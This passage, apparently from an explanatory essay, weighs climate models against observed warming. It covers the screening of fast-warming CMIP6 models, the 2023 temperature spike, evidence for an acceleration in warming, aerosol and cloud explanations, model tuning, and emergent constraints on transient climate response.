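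Neighbouring trends in the graph share almost all their data, and every trend ends in the same warm years, so a run of trends above the model range is closer to one finding than to many. A graph ending in 2012 would have shown recent trends below the models instead. Hausfather mentions that Nick Stokes, who analysed Hansen's scenario files, has experimented with displays that vary both the start and the end date. These displays remove the dependence on the end date but are harder to read.

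### Screening out the fast-warming models

The excess in CMIP6 comes from a group of "hot models", some with an ECS above 5 °C. *2024 global temperature record is consistent with model-predicted warming* (Mann, Steinman and colleagues, 2026) gives an average ECS of about 3.8 °C for CMIP6, compared with 3.3 °C for CMIP5. Because of this excess, the IPCC produced its own assessed projections in 2021 instead of using the raw CMIP6 average. In 2022, Hausfather and four colleagues proposed a simpler method in *Nature*, keeping only the models whose TCR lies within the IPCC's likely range of 1.4 to 2.2 °C.

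Of the 44 models that Mann and colleagues used, 23 remain after this screen. These 23 warm at about the observed rate since 1970. Their average passes 1.5 °C above pre-industrial levels around 2030, compared with around 2025 for the full CMIP6 average.

This agreement is partly circular, because TCR largely determines how fast a model warms under historical forcing. If forcing grows by 0.41 watts per square metre per decade, a TCR of 1.4 to 2.2 °C gives a trend of

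$$\frac{1.4 \times 0.41}{3.7} = 0.16 \quad\text{to}\quad \frac{2.2 \times 0.41}{3.7} = 0.24 \text{ °C per decade}$$

The observed trend of about 0.2°C per decade is in the middle of the range for models that pass the screen. Any model that passes will therefore come fairly close to the record, whatever its other faults. The IPCC's range for transient climate response (TCR) also rests partly on the observed warming, so researchers are partly using the record to choose the models they then compare with it.

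The screen is still reasonable for making projections. The IPCC's range also draws on evidence from outside the temperature record, and there is little reason to give a model full weight if several kinds of evidence suggest its response is too strong. But the fit of the screened models is not evidence that CMIP6 was right. A test of CMIP6 should use all its models, which is partly why RealClimate plots both versions.

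Mann and colleagues raise a different objection, that the choice of criteria could be seen as subjective and could introduce a bias. They instead multiply the CMIP6 average by a factor $\beta$, chosen by regression to fit the observations from 1880 to 2022. This avoids discarding models, but it is circular in the same way, since the fitted curve must roughly match the record.

For the full ensemble, $\beta$ ranges from 0.94 to 1.04 across three temperature records, so the CMIP6 average needs almost no correction over the whole period, even though it has warmed much too fast since 1970. Too little warming before then must have offset the excess. Models with too much aerosol cooling and too high a sensitivity would produce this pattern, although errors in the early ocean measurements may contribute. For the screened models, $\beta$ is between 1.02 and 1.12, so they warm slightly too little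 over the whole period.

### How rare the jump of 2023 was

Global temperature rose by 0.29 °C from 2022 to 2023, about as much as a decade of forced warming. Raghuraman, Soden and colleagues (2024), in *The 2023 global warming spike was driven by the El Niño–Southern Oscillation*, searched for jumps of at least 0.25 °C in 58,021 years of control runs from 64 models. Nearly 90% of the jumps came with an El Niño, and they were much more common when a long La Niña came first, as it did from 2020 to 2022. The models differed greatly, with a long La Niña followed by an El Niño producing a jump about half the time in one model and never in another.

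Mika Rantanen and Ari Laaksonen studied a single month, September 2023, which beat the previous September record by 0.5 °C. They found that internal variability alone was extremely unlikely to produce that margin (Finnish Meteorological Institute, 2024). Raghuraman and colleagues also found the September jump extremely rare, but noted that jumps in some other months of the record, such as May 1977, had probabilities below 1% too. Choosing the most extreme month after the event makes it look more exceptional, just as choosing a start date does.

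Terhaar, Burger and colleagues studied the ocean instead in *Record sea surface temperature jump in 2023–2024 unlikely but not unexpected* (2025). From April 2023 to March 2024, the sea surface was on average 0.25 °C warmer than in the previous record year. No earlier record had been broken by more than 0.16 °C. They estimated the odds of such a jump from artificial temperature series with the observed trend and variability, then counted similar jumps in 270 runs of 35 climate models.

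Mann and colleagues estimated how often a year would be at least as warm as 2024 by adding 40,000 simulated histories of natural variability to their scaled CMIP6 average.

| Event | Estimated frequency | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Annual temperature jumps by at least 0.25 °C, without forcing | 1.6% of years | Raghuraman and colleagues |
| The same jump, when El Niño follows a long La Niña | 10.3% of cases | Raghuraman and colleagues |
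| September beats its record by 0.5 °C | about one in 100 simulations of 1970–2050 | Finnish Meteorological Institute |
| Annual sea temperature beats its record by 0.25 °C | one in 512 years from observations, one in 1,006 in models | Terhaar and colleagues |
| A year is at least as warm as 2024 | about 12%, or one in eight | Mann and colleagues |

The estimates differ mainly because they describe different events. A large jump requires a cool starting point as well as a warm year, so it is rarer than the warm year itself. The temperature in 2024 matters more than the jump for testing long-term warming, and an event with a one-in-eight chance is no reason to reject the models. Mann and colleagues acknowledge that measurement errors from the early twentieth century and the Second World War may have inflated their estimate of variability. If so, 2024 was more unusual than they calculated.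 Their lowest probability, 4.2%, comes from GISTEMP and the screened models.

Terhaar and colleagues found 11 such jumps in the model runs, all during an El Niño, and not only in the hot models. After eight of them, the sea surface cooled to its earlier level. The other three were in two models with very high TCRs, and even there the temperature returned to its long-term trend within eight years. None of the runs combined the global jump with a North Atlantic jump as large as the observed one, which beat the previous record by 0.42 °C. Chance variation in the Pacific therefore explains the global jump better than the North Atlantic one.

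### Whether the warming rate has changed

A single jump does not show whether the underlying rate has increased. In *A recent surge in global warming is not detectable yet*, Beaulieu, Gallagher and colleagues (2024) searched four temperature records up to 2023 for change points, the dates when the slope of the trend changes. They found one in the 1960s or early 1970s in each record and none afterwards. In HadCRUT5, the most likely date for a later change was 2012, when the slope rose from 0.19 to 0.29 °C per decade. Given the year-to-year variability and the freedom to choose the date, the slope after 2012 would have needed to be at least 0.39 °C per decade for the change to be statistically significant.

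The test could easily miss a real change. An increase from 0.19 to 0.27 °C per decade is about 42%. For a change in 2010, Beaulieu and colleagues estimated that the smallest detectable increase was 84% with data to 2024, and would be 58% with data to 2030 and 39% with data to 2040. If forced warming has risen to 0.27 °C per decade, their method would probably not detect the increase in the raw data until the late 2030s.

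Foster and Rahmstorf detected an acceleration only in their adjusted records. Using a change-point test, they dated it to between February 2013 and February 2014 in all five of these records. When they left out the warm years 2023 and 2024, the acceleration remained significant in only two, NASA's and NOAA's.

The size of the acceleration is much less certain than its existence. Fitting two straight lines that meet at the change point gives a current rate of 0.34 to 0.42 °C per decade, while fitting a smooth curve gives 0.25 to 0.29. Foster and Rahmstorf prefer the first estimate because trends over moving ten-year periods agree with it better. But a short final segment is sensitive to any El Niño warmth that the adjustment did not remove, and choosing the date that gives the clearest break tends to exaggerate the change in slope.

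Vera-Valdés (2026), in *Detecting acceleration in global mean temperature using supralinear trends*, shows mathematically that a test for a sudden break will also find one in a trend that only curves upward gradually. The date of 2013 or 2014 may therefore not mark any event. His main alternative adds a gently curving term to the trend:

$$x_t = \alpha + \lambda t + \beta\,t\log t + \varepsilon_t$$

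Here $x_t$ is the temperature in month $t$, $\alpha$ and $\lambda$ set the straight line, and $\varepsilon_t$ is noise. A positive $\beta$ means warming is accelerating. After he allowed for El Niño and the sun, $\beta$ was significantly positive in all five records for 1970 to 2025.

Vera-Valdés then repeated the test with 432 end dates and corrected for the number of tests. Acceleration first became detectable in mid-2023 in NOAA's record, late 2023 in GISTEMP and mid-2024 in ERA5, but was still undetectable in HadCRUT5 and Berkeley Earth at the end of 2025. The results also depend on starting in 1970. The evidence was close to the threshold for detection, so small differences in data and method decided the result, which explains much of the disagreement between the earlier papers.

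*Spatial emergence of acceleration in global warming* (2026) applies a statistical model to the gridded HadCRUT5 temperature record and finds that acceleration emerges earlier at high latitudes than in the global average.

In *Pace of global warming has nearly doubled since 2015, reveals study* (Tandon 2026), however, Mann says that the planet is warming at a roughly constant rate and that El Niño caused the recent spikes. His paper with Steinman supports a narrower claim, that recent temperatures agree with the models. That agreement is not evidence of a constant rate, because warming in the models speeds up. Lenssen reports that the average trend in the screened CMIP6 models rises from 0.18 °C per decade for 2000–2012 to 0.30 °C per decade for 2013–2025, although individual runs vary so much that the two sets of trends overlap.

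The 2026 estimate of human-caused warming is 0.27 °C per decade for 2016–2025, with a range of 0.2 to 0.4. Hausfather told Tandon that he doubted anyone could confidently replace 0.27 with 0.35, because removing El Niño from the record is "more of an art than a science". Beaulieu welcomed the agreement between the five records but said the acceleration might be temporary.

### Variability, aerosols or clouds

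Natural variability clearly explains part of the surge, and falling aerosol pollution is the leading explanation for the rest. Foster and Rahmstorf cite research finding that human forcing grew by 0.4 watts per square metre per decade in 2000–2009 and 0.6 in 2010–2019, mainly because aerosol cooling weakened. With a TCR of 1.8 °C, this faster growth would raise forced warming from about 0.19 to 0.29 °C per decade. An increase of that size does not require a new feedback or unusually high sensitivity.

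Shipping has received the most attention because international limits on sulphur in fuel took effect suddenly in 2020. Mann and colleagues cite an estimate that cleaner fuel added at most 0.09 watts per square metre by 2024, which would have warmed the planet by less than 0.03 °C. Hansen, Kharecha and colleagues argue that the forcing was at least a few tenths of a watt per square metre over the past decade (*Yes, 2026 is on Track to be the Hottest Year*, 2026). With a TCR of 1.8 °C, a forcing of 0.3 watts per square metre would eventually add about 0.15 °C, a substantial part of the recent warmth.

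The sudden jump is weak evidence for the larger shipping estimate. Friedrich Burger, a co-author of the ocean study, says in the University of Bern's *Why the ocean temperature has suddenly risen* that cleaner fuel may have contributed, but models produce such jumps without it. The exceptional North Atlantic warmth is better evidence for some shipping effect, because the models left out the sudden fall in ship emissions and did not reproduce both jumps together.

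Hansen and colleagues argue more broadly that ECS is 4 to 5 °C rather than about 3 °C. They say global sulphur emissions changed little between 1970 and 2005 but spread to cleaner regions, where each tonne has a stronger effect on clouds. Aerosol cooling would then have grown by about 0.5 watts per square metre over that period, whereas in the IPCC's best estimate it stayed nearly constant. That growth would have offset more of the greenhouse warming, so the climate would have to be more sensitive to have warmed as much as it did.

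The following calculation uses their round figure of 0.45 watts per square metre per decade for greenhouse forcing and assumes that net forcing now grows by 0.6 in both cases.

| | Constant aerosol cooling, 1970–2005 | Aerosol cooling grew by 0.5 W/m² |
|---|---|---|
| Net forcing growth, 1970–2005, W/m² per decade | 0.45 | 0.31 |
| TCR needed for warming of 0.2 °C per decade | 1.6 °C | 2.4 °C |
| Forced warming with net growth of 0.6, °C per decade | 0.27 | 0.39 |

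The first column matches the current estimate of human-caused warming, with variability accounting for the rest of the 15-year trend. The second matches almost the whole trend without variability. Both are slightly too high because temperature lags behind when forcing accelerates. The second column shows another problem with screening. Its TCR of 2.4 °C is above the upper limit of 2.2 °C, so if Hansen is right about aerosols, the screen removes some of the more accurate models.

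Hansen and colleagues also point to satellite measurements showing that the Earth has reflected less sunlight since 2000. They attribute most of this to clouds that shrink or thin as the planet warms, which would be a strong feedback. They also cite the last ice age, which they estimate was about 7 °C colder than the present warm period. Finally, they argue that the Earth must be sensitive because it froze almost completely about 600 million years ago, when the sun was only about 6% dimmer than today.

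The ice-age evidence is valuable because it does not depend on recent aerosols. The cloud evidence is harder to interpret because cleaner air and the pattern of ocean warming also change clouds, and 25 years of satellite data cannot easily separate these causes. Hansen and colleagues say they are more than 99% certain that ECS is significantly above 3 °C, which seems too confident when the argument from recent warming depends on an aerosol forcing that nobody measured. Even so, their range lies within the IPCC's very likely range of 2 to 5 °C.

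A decline in aerosol cooling, combined with natural variability, is currently the best-supported explanation for the recent temperature surge. It fits the size of the surge without requiring a change in the accepted range of climate sensitivity, but the surge alone does not rule out a stronger cloud feedback.

### What the El Niño of 2026 can test

In September 2026, the new El Niño broke the daily temperature record for the central Pacific region that scientists use to monitor El Niño. Hausfather reports that nearly all forecasts show it becoming the strongest on record. Because global temperature responds some months later, he expects the largest effect in 2027. He projects that 2027 will be about 1.7 °C above pre-industrial levels, with a 96% chance of setting an annual record.

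Hansen and colleagues presented 2026 as a test of their ideas. In June they predicted that it would be the warmest year on record, while Hausfather put the chance at about 27%. By November he had raised it to 67%. If their theory had made a record certain, a record would favour the theory over Hausfather's June forecast by almost four to one. But a stronger El Niño than expected would also raise the odds of a record, whatever the climate sensitivity, so a record would be much weaker evidence about sensitivity than that ratio suggests. A record in 2027 would be even weaker evidence, because both sides expect one.

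Comparing similar stages of El Niño is more useful. Hansen and colleagues found that the sea surface in the first months of 2026 was at least 0.1 °C warmer than in 2023, the year the last El Niño began. Three years of forced warming would add 0.08 °C at a rate of 0.27 °C per decade, or 0.12 °C at 0.39 °C per decade. Both are close to the observed difference, and two individual years are too noisy to distinguish between the rates.

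The El Niño will also make short trends look steeper. If human-caused warming reaches about 1.42 °C in 2027 and the observed temperature is 1.7 °C, that one year will add about 0.07 °C per decade to the trend for 2013–2027. The years after the event will be a better test. After ten years, forced warming at 0.27 and at 0.39 °C per decade would differ by 0.12 °C, which should be visible in an average over several years but not in a single year.

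### The Department of Energy report

In July 2025, the US Department of Energy released a critical review of climate science by the Climate Working Group (John Christy, Judith Curry, Steven Koonin, Ross McKitrick and Roy Spencer). RealClimate's post archive, *Model-Obs Comparisons*, links the review's release to an attempt by the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to rescind its 2009 endangerment finding, that greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare. Among other things, the group wrote that climate models run too hot.

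The group's members have long based this claim mainly on temperatures in the atmosphere above the tropics. Spencer's *Tropical Tropospheric Temperature Trends, 1979-2025* compares 39 models with averages from weather balloons, satellites and reanalyses, and finds that every model warmed faster than all three. If the real world were one more draw from the same distribution as the models, it would warm more slowly than all 39 only one time in 40. The discrepancy is real and agrees with McKitrick's earlier tests. However, it concerns temperatures in the atmosphere, not at the surface, and the unusual pattern of Pacific warming may explain part of it. Averaging the satellite records also hides the disagreement between them.

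Whether models overstate surface warming depends on the model generation and the period. "Too hot" fairly describes the full CMIP6 average since 1970, but not CMIP3, and it barely applies to CMIP5 once the models' temperatures are blended. Since 2011, observed surface temperatures have risen faster than the averages of all three generations.

A subtler argument is that models can match the observed warming and still be too sensitive. In *Why matching of CMIP5 model-simulated to observed warming does not indicate model skill* (2023), a post on Curry's blog, Lewis noted that forcing grew by about 1.8 watts per square metre between 1970 and 2020 in the CMIP5 models, but by 2.6 in the IPCC's 2021 estimate. Lewis concluded that the models matched the observed warming only because they were 40 to 50% too sensitive.

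The argument is sound in principle, and correcting the forcing is the right way to test it, but the size of the excess is less certain. Lewis notes that the CMIP5 forcings may be up to 10% too low, and that allowing for the ocean's delay could reduce his lower figure by about another 10%. Together, these corrections would cut the excess at the lower end from 40% to about 15%. His result also depends on the IPCC's aerosol estimates. Hansen uses a different aerosol history to argue that sensitivity is higher than the IPCC's best estimate, whereas Lewis concludes that it is lower. Settling their disagreement from the temperature record would require better knowledge of the forcing.

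Scientists responded to the Department of Energy's review within weeks. Andrew Dessler and Robert Kopp coordinated a detailed critique, which appeared at the start of September 2025. RealClimate has also published criticism of how Spencer compares models with observations. The main reply about the hot models is that the IPCC had already recognised the problem and adjusted its projections, so excess warming in the raw CMIP6 average does not carry over directly to them. This is a good defence of the projections, but it means accepting that some of the models warm too fast.

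The department disbanded the group on 3 September 2025 and told the court the next day in a lawsuit brought by the Environmental Defense Fund and the Union of Concerned Scientists. Gavin Schmidt interpreted the filing as a withdrawal of the review, and expected that nobody would properly answer the public comments on it. Koonin took part in a public debate on the review in early 2026, and RealClimate's response also discussed Scafetta's ranking of the CMIP6 models. In August, the site pointed to a new paper that contradicts what the review said about temperatures in the stratosphere, the layer above the troposphere.

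## Using past warming to judge future projections

A model that matches past warming may have the right physics, but its developers may also have adjusted it to match. If so, the match is weaker evidence for the model's projections, though philosophers and climate scientists disagree about how much weaker. To rely less on any single model, researchers can look for a relationship between past and future warming across many models, then use the observed warming to narrow the range of projections.

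### What modellers adjust

Tuning means changing a model in response to its own results. Modellers usually do it late in development by adjusting uncertain numbers in the approximate formulas for clouds and other small-scale processes, mainly to stop the model's climate from drifting.

Modelling centres differ in whether they also tune towards the observed warming. *Tuning the MPI-ESM1.2 Global Climate Model* (Mauritsen and Roeckner, 2020) cites a survey of 23 centres in which 35% called twentieth-century warming an important target and 30% did not consider it at all. The CMIP5 models warmed by 0.25 to 1.17 °C between 1900 and 1999, and RealClimate pointed out in 2016 that precise tuning could not produce such a wide spread. Looser adjustments are still possible, such as rejecting a version that warms far too fast.

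In 2013, modellers at the Max Planck Institute for Meteorology in Hamburg corrected several programming errors in their climate model and found that its equilibrium climate sensitivity (ECS) had doubled from 3.5 to about 7 °C. Low clouds over the tropical oceans disappeared quickly as the simulated climate warmed, which let in more sunlight. The previous version had already warmed more than the real world, so the team rejected the new one and decided to bring the ECS down to about 3 °C.

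Measuring ECS in the usual way took weeks or months for each version. The team used a shortcut, running only the atmosphere for ten years with normal sea temperatures and for another ten with the sea 4 °C warmer. The difference gave $\lambda$, the extra heat lost to space per degree of warming. Because ECS is inversely proportional to $\lambda$,

$$\text{ECS}_{new} \approx \text{ECS}_{old} \times \frac{\lambda_{old}}{\lambda_{new}}$$

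and a version with half the old $\lambda$ has twice the old ECS. Both runs could finish overnight.

The most effective adjustment was to increase the mixing of air between shallow tropical clouds and their surroundings. The rising air then leaves more moisture 1 to 3 km above the surface, and cloud gained there offsets some of the cloud lost lower down. Some other changes that reduced the ECS also thinned the Arctic sea ice or made tropical land too dry, so the team had to compromise. The final ECS was 2.8 °C.

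The average of 100 runs with the new atmosphere model closely followed the observed warming. The same ensemble performed best in Suarez-Gutierrez and colleagues' comparison, partly because of choices its developers had made when building the model.

Mauritsen and Roeckner also tested whether they could have kept the high sensitivity and offset it with stronger aerosol cooling. In a simple energy balance model, an ECS of 7 °C produced about 0.5 °C too much warming. Strengthening the aerosol cooling from 0.65 to about 1.5 watts per square metre corrected the total warming but made the model too cold from the 1960s to the early 2000s. Matching the whole temperature curve with cancelling errors is therefore harder than matching the total warming.

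### Can the same data build a model and confirm it?

Many climate scientists think that data used to tune a model cannot also count in its favour. The philosophers Steele and Werndl (2013), in *Climate Models, Calibration, and Confirmation*, disagree. They treat a model design $M$ as a set of versions $M_i$ with different settings, each with some probability before anyone looks at the data $E$. The probability of the data under that design is an average over its versions:

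$$P(E \mid M) = \sum_i P(E \mid M_i)\,P(M_i \mid M)$$

The same data can then favour one setting over another, which is tuning, and one design over another, which is confirmation.

Suppose the observed trend is 0.18 °C per decade, with a standard error of 0.03, and two designs each have four equally plausible settings. The likelihoods below are relative to a perfect fit.

| Design | Trends with its four settings, °C per decade | Likelihood after tuning | Average likelihood |
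|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.15, 0.18, 0.21, 0.24 | 1 | 0.59 |
| B | 0.18, 0.28, 0.38, 0.48 | 1 | 0.25 |

Both designs match the record perfectly after tuning, but the data still favour design A by about 2.3 to 1, because more of its plausible settings gave a trend close to the observed one. By this standard, matching the record is only modest evidence for the Max Planck model, since changing one uncertain number could roughly halve the model's sensitivity.

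The philosopher John Worrall is stricter, arguing that data used to choose a setting support that setting over others but do not support the design itself. For example, astronomers had to adjust Ptolemy's theory to reproduce the apparent backward motion of the planets, whereas that motion follows directly from Copernicus's theory. Steele and Werndl (2016), in *Model-Selection Theory*, reply that the answer depends on the theory of confirmation. Some statistical methods give new data a special role because a flexible design can fit noise, but even those methods allow the same data to be used both to choose a setting and to support the design.

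Frisch (2014), in *A Philosopher's Look at Model-Tuning*, gives a reason to value a model's successful predictions more than its ability to reproduce known results. He argues that a successful prediction can be evidence that a model, including a climate model, has good features that are hard to detect in any other way. If modellers already know the answer, they may be able to reproduce it without those features.

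Frisch's advice is easier to follow in practice than Steele and Werndl's calculation, which requires a probability for each setting that does not already reflect the data. Climate modellers have known the temperature record all along. Steele and Werndl recognise the danger and compare it to a detective who suspects a guest because of an earring found at the crime scene, then counts the earring as further evidence against her. Rejected model versions make the problem worse. Mauritsen and Roeckner note that CMIP3 and CMIP5 contained fewer very sensitive models than random differences in model development should produce, perhaps because some centres discarded them. Temperatures measured after a model was finished are a safer test because nobody has to reconstruct these choices.

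Even new data may be of little help in judging projections of the distant future. If a process that will matter in 2100 has had no effect on temperature so far, researchers cannot use the record to test whether a model represents it correctly. Steele and Werndl explain that researchers would also have to consider the possibility that every available model is wrong, and nobody knows how probable the observations would be in that case. Anyone who bases a forecast on past warming therefore needs a physical reason to expect past and future warming to be related.

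### How an emergent constraint works

An emergent constraint is a relationship across models between something observable now and something in the future. For the transient climate response (TCR), the usual observable is the warming since about 1980. Greenhouse gases have dominated the change in forcing since then, so models that respond strongly to carbon dioxide should also simulate rapid warming over this period.

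Researchers calculate the past warming in each model, plot the model's TCR against it and fit a straight line:

$$\text{TCR} = s\,\Delta T + \eta$$

Here $\Delta T$ is the past warming, $s$ is the slope and $\eta$ is the intercept. If warming were exactly proportional to forcing, $s$ would equal $F_{2\times}/\Delta F$, as in the earlier formula for TCR, and $\eta$ would be zero. The fitted intercept allows for departures from proportionality. Researchers then use the fitted equation to calculate the TCR from the observed warming.

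Consider five invented models:

| Model | Past trend, °C per decade | TCR, °C |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 2.2 |
| 4 | 0.30 | 2.3 |
| 5 | 0.35 | 3.0 |

The best-fitting line has a slope of 7.8 and an intercept of 0.15. If the observed trend is 0.20 °C per decade, the estimate is

$$7.8 \times 0.20 + 0.15 = 1.71 \text{ °C}$$

The models scatter around the line with a standard deviation of about 0.16 °C. If the observed trend has a standard error of 0.015 °C per decade, that adds an uncertainty of 7.8 × 0.015 = 0.12 °C. The two combined give a standard deviation of 0.20 °C and a 90% range of about 1.4 to 2.0 °C. A full calculation would widen this range because five models are too few to fix the line precisely.

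The slope makes the TCR estimate sensitive to small errors in the record. Raising the observed trend by 0.01 °C per decade raises the estimate by about 0.08 °C.

Tuning can weaken the method. If modellers correct a model's past warming by lowering its sensitivity, as the Max Planck team did, the model moves roughly along the line. If they add aerosol cooling instead, the past warming falls but the TCR stays the same, so the model moves away from the line.

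### Estimates before 2026

*The upper end of climate model temperature projections is inconsistent with past warming* (2013), by Peter Stott and colleagues, used a related method. Stott's team estimated how much greenhouse gases and other forcings had already changed temperature patterns, then combined several CMIP5 models into one projection consistent with those changes. Under RCP4.5, they projected that the 2020s would be 0.35 to 0.82 °C warmer than 1986–2005, compared with 0.48 to 1.00 °C in the raw model range.

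The 2020s aren't over, so any check is rough. At the GISTEMP rate of 0.23 °C per decade, the warming between the midpoints of the two periods would be about 0.67 °C, which is inside both ranges and about equally far from the middle of each. The observations so far support lowering the top of the model range, but they don't show that the constrained range was better centred.

Similar studies followed when the fast-warming CMIP6 models appeared. *Past warming trend constrains future warming in CMIP6 models* (Stolpe, Tokarska and colleagues, 2020) found that constraining the models with the observed trend reduced the median warming projection for 2050 by over 16% under high emissions and 14% under ambitious cuts. For 2090, the reductions were over 14% and 8%. According to CONSTRAIN's *Is the strong warming in some CMIP6 climate models likely?*, the study used trends from 1981 to 2014 and 1981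 to 2017, and most of the models with a high ECS had warmed more than observed.

Its estimate of TCR was 1.6 ± 0.4 °C, with 66% confidence. Another 2020 study, by Femke Nijsse and colleagues, used data to 2019 and found 1.7 ± 0.7 °C with 90% confidence. In 2021, the IPCC combined such results with other evidence and gave a best estimate of 1.8 °C, with a very likely range of 1.2 to 2.4 °C.

The choice of temperature record affected these early results. HadCRUT5 shows about 0.02 °C per decade more warming than HadCRUT4 since the 1970s, a difference that would raise the estimate in the example above by about 0.16 °C. *Reduced Complexity Model Intercomparison Project Phase 2*, a comparison of simple climate models, found that matching the models to HadCRUT5 instead of HadCRUT4 made their projections noticeably warmer.

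### Adding the record years

Boardman, Clarke and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent constraints on climate sensitivity and recent record-breaking warm years*, asked whether the record warmth of 2023 and 2024 should change the estimate. They took one run from each of 31 CMIP6 models and averaged four observational records. To reduce the effect of El Niño, they smoothed each series over 11 years, so the comparison runs from the 1975–1985 average to the 2014–2024 average.

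Boardman and colleagues estimated a transient climate response (TCR) of 1.81 °C, with a 90% range of 1.28 to 2.33 °C. Adding data from 2020 to 2024 raised the central estimate by less than 0.05 °C. The estimate is about 0.1 °C higher than those of the 2020 studies, and they attribute this difference mainly to the change from HadCRUT4 to newer data.

Smoothing did not appear to hide the recent warmth, since shortening the window to five years made no significant difference. Using 10,000 random combinations of other runs from the same models also changed little. Boardman and colleagues found that their method might understate natural variability by a factor of up to 2.7. Correcting for this widened the range only to 1.18–2.42 °C, because most of the uncertainty comes from the scatter of the models around the line. More years of temperature data will therefore narrow the range only slightly.

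### Sunlight absorbed and heat emitted

Satellites provide a separate test. Since 2001, the CERES instruments have measured the sunlight the Earth absorbs and the heat it emits to space. The difference is the energy imbalance, $N$ in the heat budget.

Models with very different sensitivities can produce similar growth in this imbalance. The invented example below shows how, with figures in watts per square metre per decade.

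| Model | Change in absorbed sunlight | Change in emitted heat | Change in imbalance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low TCR | +0.2 | −0.2 | +0.4 |
| High TCR | +0.9 | +0.5 | +0.4 |

A model with a high TCR loses more reflective cloud and ice as it warms, so it absorbs more sunlight. It also emits more heat because its surface is warmer. In a model with a low TCR, the surface may warm too slowly to offset the reduction in emitted heat caused by the extra carbon dioxide.

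Gunnar Myhre and colleagues compared 37 models with the satellite data in 2025. CICERO's *Observed trend in Earth energy imbalance* (2025), a summary from Myhre's institute, reports that models with an equilibrium climate sensitivity (ECS) below 2.9 °C showed a much smaller increase in absorbed sunlight than the satellites measured. Models with an ECS below 2.5 °C could not reproduce the measurements even when the comparison allowed for models underestimating the effect of cleaner air.

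Gyuleva, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Recent Temperature and Energy Imbalance Trends Point to Higher Estimates of Future Warming*, turned this comparison into an emergent constraint on TCR. They plotted each model's trend in sunlight against its trend in heat, and the models fell close to a line. A model's position along that line correlated with its TCR at 0.73, compared with 0.87 for surface warming since 1981.

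Twenty-four years of satellite data are enough to test the models because natural variability is small compared with the differences between models. The satellite test is also closer to a new test than another comparison with the thermometer record would be. Modellers tune their models, directly or indirectly, to the surface temperature and the total imbalance, but Gyuleva and colleagues know of no systematic tuning to sunlight and heat separately.

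However, the measured total energy imbalance is now almost double what the models predicted, according to Vrouwenvelder's (2025) summary of a paper by Thorsten Mauritsen and colleagues. The likely cause is that the Earth reflects less sunlight than it did. The models may have missed this because they have the wrong pattern of sea temperatures or the wrong aerosol effects.

If air pollution fell faster than the models assumed, some of the extra absorbed sunlight is forcing rather than a response to warming, and the satellite constraint would overestimate TCR. Myhre's analysis allows for aerosols, so this objection is a weak defence of models with a very low sensitivity, but that allowance doesn't show that the highest estimates are right. The measurements also come from a single satellite product. Ocean floats independently confirm the growth in the total imbalance, but they can't measure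 sunlight and emitted heat separately.

### Where the higher range comes from

Gyuleva and colleagues estimated a TCR of 1.9 to 2.6 °C. The lower end of this range is above Boardman's central estimate, but the two studies agree closely when they use similar evidence.

| Evidence | Period | Central TCR, °C | 90% range, °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boardman, surface temperature | 1975–2024 | 1.81 | 1.28–2.33 |
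| Gyuleva, surface temperature, unfiltered | 1981–2024 | 1.7 | 1.2–2.2 |
| Gyuleva, surface temperature, filtered | 1981–2024 | 1.8 | up to 2.3 |
| Gyuleva, surface temperature, filtered | 2001–2024 | 2.0 | up to 2.6 |
| Gyuleva, satellite data, unfiltered | 2001–2024 | 2.4 | 1.8–3.0 |

The filter uses each year's map of surface temperatures to estimate and remove natural variability. It raised the observed trend for 1981–2024 by only 0.010 °C per decade and the estimated transient climate response (TCR) by 0.1 °C. For 1981–2014, which includes most of the slow warming but not the recent surge, it raised the trend by 0.026 °C per decade and the TCR estimate by 0.21 °C. Natural variability therefore made the estimates from older studies ending in 2014 too low, but most of this bias had disappeared by 2024.

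The studies also used different models and temperature data. Gyuleva and colleagues included only models with at least five runs, gave each model family equal weight and used air temperatures from ERA5. Boardman and colleagues compared the models' air temperatures with records that use water temperature at sea. Correcting the observed trend by 7% would raise their TCR by about 0.1 °C, judging by the slope in the invented example. These differences seem to matter little, since the long-period surface estimates are 1.81 and 1.8 °C, and Gyuleva and colleagues got similar results with other temperature records.

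The higher range therefore comes mainly from the satellite data and the shorter period. Gyuleva and colleagues reasoned that a good model should match both the surface and satellite trends, so they looked for TCR values consistent with both. The lower limit of 1.9 °C came from the satellite data, and the upper limit of 2.6 °C came from the surface trend since 2001. Using the trend since 1981 instead would have lowered the upper limit to 2.3 °C.

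The overlap between two ranges is not necessarily a 90% range. If we treat the satellite and surface results as independent and normally distributed, and weight each by the inverse of its variance, the surface trend since 2001 gives a combined range of about 1.85 to 2.6 °C, almost the same as the published range. The surface trend since 1981 gives about 1.75 to 2.45 °C, centred on 2.1 °C. However, the satellite and surface results come from the same group of models, so errors the models share could make these ranges too narrow.

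More seriously, no model matched both the surface trend since 1981 and the satellite trends since 2001. When both tests covered 2001 to 2024, only one model family passed. The models may misrepresent the link between surface warming and radiation, which would make an estimate that combines the two hard to trust. Gyuleva and colleagues suggest that processes in the real climate may also have changed, making strong future warming more likely. But they could not rule out that the shorter surface trend gives a higher TCR because of natural variability, and they warn in a conference abstract that estimates from short recent trends are much more uncertain.

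In Aris (2026), *The world is on track to warm 25% more*, the climate scientist Drew Shindell calls the study's removal of natural variability a valuable step but is not yet convinced that radiation trends are a good way to judge models. Gyuleva says in the same article that the results need confirmation from other sources. The article's claim that the discarded hot models were right is too strong, because a TCR range of 1.9 to 2.6 °C would readmit some models that the usual screen removes, but not those with a TCR near 3 °C.

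### A bias that all the models may share

An emergent constraint depends on the real climate following the same relationship as the models. If every model has the same error, the fit across models can be very tight and still give the wrong answer for the real world.

Armour and colleagues argue that entering the observed warming trend into a relationship derived from climate models gives too low an estimate of the transient climate response (TCR). In the models, the oceans warm in a similar pattern during the historical period and in the long run, so past warming is a good guide to sensitivity. The real oceans have warmed in a different pattern, which slowed global warming.

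In the invented example, Armour and colleagues' correction of 0.05 to 0.09 °C per decade would raise the observed trend from 0.20 to 0.25–0.29 °C per decade, and the estimated TCR from 1.7 to 2.1–2.4 °C. The filter that Gyuleva and colleagues used added only 0.026 °C per decade for 1981–2014, so it may have removed less than half of the effect.

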